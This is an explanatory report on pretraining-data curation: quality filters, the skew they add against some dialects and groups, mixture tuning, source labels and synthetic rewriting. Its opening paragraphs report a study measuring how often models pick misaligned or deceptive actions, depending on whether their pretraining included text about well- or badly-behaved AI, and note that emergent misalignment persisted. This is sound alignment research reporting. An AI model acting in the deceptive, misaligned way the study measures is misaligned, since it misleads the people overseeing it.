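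All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example dialogues followed by preference training. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article and podcast questions, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI did so on 9%. The gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may have made the behaviour easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment.

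The documents on good behaviour also worked when they were added only near the end of pretraining. In one comparison of post-trained models, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. Adding them lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, although the researchers trained only one model per version and can't tell how much of the drop is due to chance.

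The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose when someone spells out both options. They don't show what the model would do during a long task with real tools, where nobody points out that one action is deceptive. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and note that models of this size can't do such tasks. In their tests, the added documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of unsafe data makes it misbehave more generally.

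## What do quality filters remove, and what skew do they add?

Most filtering selects for what developers call quality, a vaguer criterion than toxicity. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers use programs to judge each page by clues such as its punctuation, its vocabulary or its resemblance to text they already like. These filters remove a lot of noise, but they also remove some people's pages more often than others', which adds skew to the corpus.

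### Rules and word lists

C4's simple filters deleted every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a full stop or similar punctuation. They then dropped any document that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket (a sign of program code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that of 1.1 billion English documents, 395 million were left after every step except the word list, and 365 million after the word list too.

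The list was meant to stop a search engine from suggesting such words, and it works badly as a test of whole documents. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Judging by the totals, the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the kept ones about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

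C4's punctuation rule would delete the ingredients from a bread recipe but keep the instructions, because a line such as "500 g strong flour" has no full stop. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that the rule deletes headings for the same reason.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested C4's rules separately. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. For FineWeb they looked for something less wasteful. They calculated over 50 statistics for two versions of an old crawl, one of which had produced worse models than the other, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse version. This gave them 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training models. They kept three:

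| Remove a document if | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.5% |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

Together these FineWeb rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They treat the recipe differently, removing the whole page if it has twelve short lines of ingredients and five paragraphs of instructions, because 71% of its lines are short.

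Rule-based filters drop many useful pages, at least as judged by a language model. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to judge 5,000 pages. Depending on the rule, it rated 31% to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping. A different judge or prompt could give quite different figures.

### Perplexity and trained classifiers

Other filters compare a page's wording with a reference text. A developer can train a small language model on Wikipedia, measure its perplexity on every web page and keep the pages where it is lowest. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is 50 if the model gives each token on the page a probability of 1/50. A short biography in an encyclopedic style will usually rank above an experimental poem, regardless of their quality.

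A classifier learns from examples of good pages and ordinary ones. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, describe DCLM, a project that compares filters by training identical models on the text each one keeps. Their best filter used fastText, a very simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words:

score = σ((1/n) Σ wᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and word pairs on the page, wᵢ is the learned weight of each, and the S-shaped curve σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. A weight is high if the word or pair is more common in the good examples. The classifier therefore measures vocabulary and phrasing and cannot check whether a page is true.

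The team used about 200,000 good examples and as many ordinary web documents. The good ones came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with model answers, and from high-scoring posts on the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five". This table compares them with more traditional choices, using models with 7 billion parameters. The Core score averages 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

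| Good examples | Share of documents kept | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 |

The choice of examples matters, and explanations and answers to questions worked best. The same team compared filtering methods on a smaller model, which scored 27.5 without a model-based filter, 29.0 with perplexity filtering and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. Keeping only the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank lowered the score to 26.1, so links from other sites, which Common Crawl relies on to choose what to fetch, were a poor guide to useful text.

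The finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the 240 trillion in the raw pool. The earlier rules and deduplication removed much of the rest.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers. They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Pages with a rounded score of at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, or just under 9% of FineWeb. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

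FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a school science test, from 46% to 57%, in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens each. Others have copied the method, including the makers of a German corpus described in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026). They used FineWeb-Edu's prompt to rate 500,000 German pages, so one team's wording now affects what counts as educational in two languages.

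### How a filter turns an even split into an uneven one

Suppose two groups of people each write a million web pages, and the pages are equally useful. A classifier keeps 20% of group A's pages and 10% of group B's. The corpus now has 200,000 pages from A and 100,000 from B, so an even split has become two to one. In general, the filter multiplies the original ratio by the ratio of the two pass rates:

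(A/B after filtering) = (A/B before) × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

A second filter with the same pass rates, if it worked independently of the first, would make the ratio four to one.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because the classifier scores a page's resemblance to its examples. The difference in scores doesn't have to be large either. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations between the averages is enough to produce pass rates of 20% and 10%. The same gap matters more when the filter is stricter:

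| Share of A's pages kept | Share of B's pages kept | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 2% | 0.6% | 3.2 |

Unequal pass rates don't prove that a filter is unfair. If half of B's pages were spam, a good filter should remove more of B's pages. The example assumes that the pages are equally useful, which is much harder to establish for real pages.

### Whose pages the filters remove

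In a study of the word list used to filter C4, Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate each document's dialect of American English from its vocabulary. The list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned. It was also especially likely to remove documents that mention a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mention "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual. In a sample of 50 that mention "gay", 36% were neither.

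The dialect labels are much less reliable than these percentages suggest. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 documents that the same program had labelled. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the program had assigned a 50% to 60% probability of the dialect, but in only 23% of those it had scored at 90% or higher. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. At least 12% of the labelled documents in the finished C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The list probably does remove this dialect at a higher rate, but some of the 42% must be lyrics and keyword spam.

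Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text. Thirteen gave lower scores to documents labelled African American English than to documents labelled White-aligned. The researchers used only labels with a probability of at least 80%, but the speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range, so spam may partly explain this result too. In a separate test with more reliable sources, 11 of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversations than to tweets and lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, and the researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

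Their counts include the corpora made with the two classifiers described above:

| Corpus | Documents labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so one classifier caused most of the fall from 0.03% to 0.0009%. By these figures, a page with that label was about thirty times less likely to pass than an average page. A filter for educational content should reject song lyrics and lists of rappers, but nobody checked how many of the missing pages were useful explanations written in the dialect.

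School newspapers allow a cleaner comparison, since they are the same kind of publication everywhere. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* reports the scores that the reconstructed GPT-3 filter gave to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The separate effects were modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score about one percentage point higher, and schools in entirely urban counties were predicted to score about seven points higher than those in entirely rural ones. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

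Even a 0.07 difference in score can matter. Under the formula GPT-3's developers used, an article scoring 0.37 is about 46% more likely to pass than one scoring 0.30.

Unusually, this study also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality, and it found little relation to accuracy or skill. Articles from news sites with high and low ratings for accuracy had essentially the same scores. For 12,100 English exam essays, the scores were only weakly correlated with examiners' marks (0.12). The essay question mattered much more, and essays about advertising passed far more easily than essays about travelling in a group. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction.

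The quality filters tested in *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) select pages largely by subject. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the author's occupation, interests and location from that page, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. If a filter based on Reddit-linked pages kept only the top 10% of pages, it would keep 43% of game developers' pages. If the same filter removed only the bottom 10%, it would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. A Wikipedia-based classifier gave high scores to the pages of sopranos and composers.

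Filters meant to check only a page's language also add skew. One common language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. It had trouble with foreign names and with pages that put English next to a translation. Asian sites scored lowest on all the language filters, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic.

Some results were unexpected. Individuals did better than organisations on every filter, partly because many organisations' pages are short product listings. The researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. The filters' scores also were not significantly related to a country's economic output. These filters predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, so newer filters may favour different groups.

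### Three extractors, three sets of pages

All these filters work on text that another program has extracted from the HTML. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extractors on the same Common Crawl pages and then applied DCLM's filters to each version. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, only 39% passed in more than one.

For example, if an extractor keeps the recipe's ingredient list, the resulting page is full of short lines, and a rule like FineWeb's removes it. If the extractor misclassifies the list as a navigation menu and drops it, the remaining five paragraphs pass. Existing extractors differ in a similar way. The program jusText looks for blocks of full sentences and usually discards tables, while resiliparse uses simpler rules and keeps more.

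Some sites' presence in the data depends heavily on the choice of extractor. For about a quarter of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. A developer who picks an extractor for its speed, as DCLM's did, therefore also affects which websites are well represented, without knowing which ones.

Li, Gardner and colleagues found that using all three extractors and combining the surviving pages gave up to 71% more tokens, or 58% after another round of deduplication. Models trained on the combined text did about as well on standard tests, so the pages that a single extractor loses are not noticeably worse than the ones it keeps.

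Standard tests also missed a large difference between extractors on questions about tables. When the team added pages with tables to the training text, a model trained on text extracted by resiliparse answered 11.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura (FineWeb's extractor) and 1.6% for jusText.

### Better benchmarks and what they leave out

Filter builders have evidence that filtering works. In Penedo and colleagues' tests, even basic rules clearly improved on unfiltered text, and each later step brought a further gain. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on DCLM-Baseline scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing to train. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain this result. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and retrained a model, its score rose slightly, from 51.8%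 to 52.7%.

The advantage over unfiltered text is not automatic, however. Yu and colleagues applied three well-known sets of rules to the same 17.7 billion tokens of English web text and trained models of three sizes on the results. These are the Core scores:

| Rules | Tokens left | 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 billion | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| C4 | 5.1 billion | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
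| RefinedWeb | 7.0 billion | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| FineWeb | 5.2 billion | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |

Repeated runs of the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same version of the data typically vary by about a point, so several of these differences could be chance. The poor result for C4's rules at the largest size is too big to be chance. A likely reason is that the largest model was trained on the text left after C4's filtering about eleven times over, but on the unfiltered text only about three times. Strict filtering works best when there is plenty of text to discard, as there is in English but not in most languages.

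The benchmarks are narrow. FineWeb's developers used eight English multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and they acknowledge that these don't reflect how people use models. The prompt used to filter FineWeb-Edu specified school knowledge, and ARC consists of school science questions, so the gain on ARC is less surprising. DCLM's developers leave fairness, safety and languages other than English for later work. Deas and colleagues note that tests like these are unlikely to contain any African American English, so a filter could remove all of it from the training text without lowering the score.

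Two comparisons of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu give some evidence of what the benchmarks miss. Penedo and colleagues found that the classifier had greatly increased the share of text about education and history, and reduced the shares of business, entertainment and travel. They also measured the perplexity of models trained on each dataset across many kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, scientific papers and program code, while the FineWeb model was generally better at predicting Reddit posts, ordinary web pages and tweets in African American English. Perplexity doesn't show how much worse the FineWeb-Edu model would be at answering someone who writes that way.

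## Can the corpus be rebalanced, labelled or rewritten?

A filter can only keep or discard a page. A developer who wants to keep more text can instead change how often each page appears in training, label the page with its source, or have another model rewrite it.

In the earlier example, a filter left twice as many pages from group A as from group B. Training on each of B's pages twice would make the split even again. But it wouldn't bring back the pages the filter removed, and models memorise repeated text more easily. The developer would also have to know which pages are B's. In practice, developers mostly sort pages by topic and quality, then look for the proportions that give the best benchmark scores.

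### Predicting a good mixture from small models

Trying out hundreds of mixtures on a full-sized model would cost far too much. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3's data mixture, which relies on tiny models with 30 million parameters. Each one trains on 3 billion tokens with different proportions of the same topics. The researchers then measure how well it predicts the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and common-sense question answering. For each task i, they fit a formula to the results:

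predicted loss on task i = cᵢ + exp(Σ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of topic j in the mixture, and cᵢ and Aᵢⱼ are fitted constants. Text on topic j helps more with task i when Aᵢⱼ is lower. The researchers recommend training at least three models per topic, plus three more, which makes 75 for the 24 web topics in Olmo 3. The tiny models ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as billion-parameter models did (a correlation of 0.90). Models with a million parameters were much less reliable (0.73).

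The last step is to find the shares with the lowest average predicted loss, within a limit on repetition:

pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R

Nⱼ is the number of tokens available on topic j, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the most times the developer is willing to repeat a topic. If a topic has 50 billion tokens, the run uses a trillion and k is 4, the topic can make up at most 20% of the mixture. The method also penalises mixtures that differ a lot from the natural proportions of the pool. Without this penalty, the method chose a mixture that was predicted to score better but actually scored worse.

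A billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of web pages, code and papers chosen in this way needed a third of the training steps to match one trained on the natural proportions.

Ettinger and colleagues show how much the result depends on the tests. They made separate mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code, and trained billion-parameter models on each. The scores are losses on the correct answers, in bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

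| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned to question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Tuned to mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Tuned to code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Tuned to all three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Every tuned mixture did better than the natural proportions on all three kinds of test. For the web pages, tuning greatly increased the share of science and software text.

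When Chen and colleagues loosened the limit on repetition, the share of software text rose and that of literature fell. They suggest that literature had a larger share under tight limits mainly because there wasn't enough of the more useful text. They measured usefulness on 52 particular tasks, and a developer with different tests could get a different answer. The tests could also include questions about the 19th century or text in a neglected dialect, although the small models used in the method might be too weak to give a clear signal on some of them.

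### Several copies of the best pages

The topic shares leave open which pages to use within each topic. Ettinger and colleagues divided every topic into 20 levels of quality according to their classifier, which gave 480 groups of pages. They discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the rest according to a curve:

copies(x) = C(x − 0.4)ᵖ e^(λ(x − 0.4)), for x ≥ 0.4

Here x is a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 to 1, and C, p and λ are constants chosen to give the topic its planned number of tokens. The top 5% of pages could appear at most seven times on average. Because pages are ranked only against others on the same topic, a low-scoring topic doesn't disappear, as it might under a single cut-off for the whole web.

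The team compared this with simple cut-offs, repeating the surviving pages as often as a full training run would require. The scores are again losses:

| Pages used | Average copies | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
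| Olmo 3's curve | Varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve scored best on all three measures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, repeating text by quality without changing the topics scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, much closer to the scores of the best cut-offs. Adding the topic mixture improved the scores to 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783.

Repeating pages according to their quality scores can also increase the skew that a classifier adds. Suppose that group B's average score is 0.44 standard deviations below group A's, as in the earlier example. A threshold that 5% of A's pages reach would then admit only about 1.9% of B's, and the model would train on the pages that pass up to seven times.

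### Counting copies on the web

*K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters whose developers used a different sign of quality, the number of copies of a document across 99 crawls. They reasoned that a page that stays online for years is probably worth something. They removed the duplicates but recorded how many copies each document had, then gave a weight of 3 to documents with 2 to 5 copies, 5 to those with up to 100, 8 to those with up to 1,000 and 10 to those with more. They chose the weights heuristically, guided by some small experiments.

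Giving more weight to documents with more copies preserves part of the web's skew. A page that has been on a well-connected site since 2014 may have dozens of copies in Common Crawl, while an equally good page from 2024 on an obscure site may have one. Under these weights the old page counts five times as much as the new one, rather than dozens of times as much. This still favours older text and sites with many links, and could make a model's answers less up to date. About two thirds of the English web text in the final mixture comes from documents with more than one copy.

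The very largest groups of copies were mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions, which makes a weight of 10 look odd. The weight probably did little harm, though, because these groups made up less than 0.01% of the mixture.

### Rebalancing for coverage

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraWeb* that relying on a single quality score narrows a corpus and pushes out rare knowledge. To widen coverage, they relaxed the usual rules on symbols, word counts and bullet points, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code entirely. This kept 87% of documents at this stage, while the traditional rules would have kept 33%. After further filtering, they sampled pages by nine measures of quality and by diversity across topics.

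"Diversity" here means a spread across 105 subject categories adapted from Google's advertising categories. A corpus could cover all of them and still contain hardly any text by poor people or from before 1950. The main evidence for the method is an average gain of 1.8% on benchmarks, for models with 3 billion parameters.

Languages are easier to balance because developers can identify them fairly well. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, UniMax, that spreads a training budget as evenly as possible across languages while limiting repetition. Suppose the budget is 300 billion tokens, and three languages have 200, 150 and 10 billion tokens available. An even split would give each 100 billion, but if text can be used at most four times, the smallest can supply only 40 billion. The other two then get 130 billion each. The goal here is coverage, but the smallest language still has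 only 10 billion tokens of distinct text.

### Labelling each document with its source

Rebalancing changes how much weight each source gets in the model's average, whereas labels could help the model avoid averaging the sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before every document for the first 90% of training, then omitting these labels for the last 10% so that the finished model also works with ordinary prompts.

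A label tells the model the source s in the mixture formula, which it would otherwise have to infer from the wording. In the knuckle-cracking example, an ideal model would raise the probability of "no" from 0.41 to 0.9 when given the label of a reference work, and lower it to 0.2 when given a forum's. A user could therefore ask for one source by putting its address before the question, without the developer having to remove the other from the corpus. The year prefixes on news articles and the marker on useful biographies, both described earlier, are labels of the same kind.

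Most of the evidence on web text concerns training speed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score across nine tests of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a more finely graded quality score did help, so a label's level of detail seems to matter more than its subject. A label like "science" may add little to what the model can infer from the first sentence of the text.

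When the researchers supplied two useful labels together, the web address and the fine-grained quality score, the model's final performance was about the same as with no labels. The model did not seem to use either label consistently.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial text, for which the researchers knew the hidden rules behind each document. Models trained with labels did worse on some tasks because they were less able to infer those rules from a short prompt. The labels had made it less necessary to learn that skill, which a model needs when someone types a short question without a label. The good results in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* don't rule this out, because each test prompt included five worked examples, which give a model much more information.

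A label also can't supply text that the corpus lacks. A web address identifies a site rather than a writer, so "reddit.com" covers text by millions of people, and a digital library's address can cover text from several centuries.

### Rewriting poor pages

Rewriting is the most drastic of these corrections. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common versions, in which a model turns a web page either into clear, well-organised English in the style of Wikipedia or into questions and answers.

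*Recycling the Web* (2025) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite low-quality pages. Adding the rewritten pages improved the MMLU score and the average score across 22 tests at all three sizes tried.

Yu and colleagues wanted to change only the pages that need it. Their ReScraper, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, extracts the main text of a page and then keeps it, edits out noisy parts, deletes it or rewrites it. These are the Core scores of models trained on the results:

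| Training text | 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| Best other method | 14.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| ReScraper | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

ReScraper led the best other method by about a point, so chance could explain any one of its leads, though it came first at every size. The scores combine the effects of all its operations, so they don't show how much rewriting contributed.

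ReScraper also inherits an older filter's standard of usefulness. To create its training examples, Yu and colleagues took pages that another model had marked for deletion and used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to choose which to rewrite. Pages that the classifier scored as having no educational value stayed deleted.

Ettinger and colleagues report a large gain from rewriting mathematical web pages with Qwen3 32B. Training a partly finished model on 4.3 billion tokens of rewritten text, mixed with ordinary web pages, raised its mathematics score by about 21 points. A similar run with 6.9 billion tokens of the original pages raised it by about 10.

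The quality of the source text still seems to matter when it is rewritten. *BeyondWeb* (2025) combined the same good web pages with rewritten versions of either good or poor pages. The average score was 49.2% with the rewritten good pages and 48.6% with the rewritten poor ones, a small difference. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found a larger difference in Portuguese. For a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting good text added 3.4 points and rewriting poor text added 0.5. The pattern was weaker in a smaller model.

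This seems to conflict with *Recycling the Web*, but the rewriting models were very different. The Portuguese study used a 7-billion-parameter model. *Recycling the Web* used a 70-billion-parameter model that was allowed to draw on its own knowledge and reasoning and to change a page's content. Some of the gain may therefore come from that model's earlier training rather than from the poor pages.

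### Invented facts and a uniform style

That freedom also creates a risk of invented facts, as *Recycling the Web* acknowledges. The K2-V2 team measured a related problem by having a small Mistral model write question-and-answer pairs about web pages and another model check 8,000 of the documents. On average, the page supported over 95% of the pairs. The dataset has roughly 600 million documents, so if 4% of the pairs lack support, there are more than 20 million unsupported pairs, though some will still be true.

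Errors from one rewriting model could be worse than the same number of human errors. When mistakes are scattered, a language model will mostly still produce the right answer, as in the earlier example of greedy decoding, but one rewriting model may well make the same mistake on thousands of pages. Yu and colleagues took their rewritten examples from RePro, a model trained with a reward for staying faithful to the source. The reward should reduce invented content, but it can't remove errors already in the source.

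Rewriting also tends to shorten text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web pages rewritten as Wikipedia articles averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source corpus averaged 1,243. A cap of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite explains part of the difference. Some of the lost text was surely padding, but a model asked for an encyclopedia article may also drop jokes, doubts and personal details.

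Replacing original pages with rewritten ones would keep the subject matter but lose the way people wrote about it, which is a problem for anyone who wants a corpus to represent different people or periods. For example, a useful page in African American English might fail a quality filter. Rewriting could save its facts, but a prompt for Wikipedia-like English would remove the dialect. Similarly, rewriting a medical textbook from 1888 might change the "real cause" of blood flow to its "primary driver".

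Developers mostly choose a rewriting method by its benchmark results, which are unlikely to reveal this loss. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, rewriting models and source texts to find the combination with the best performance for the least computing, then used it to produce 486 billion tokens. Yu and colleagues report that ReScraper's output is no more repetitive than its source text, but a corpus can lose a dialect without becoming more repetitive.

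The Portuguese study gives some evidence about local knowledge. Of its 44 tests, those with questions specific to Brazil were among the most affected by the quality of the source text. Results on social media text hardly changed with either quality or rewriting.

Developers can avoid some of these losses by keeping the original documents. The K2-V2 team put its questions and answers after the full text of each page, and the megadocs researchers mixed rewritten documents with the originals. The model can then still learn from the author's own words, although they make up a smaller share of its training text.
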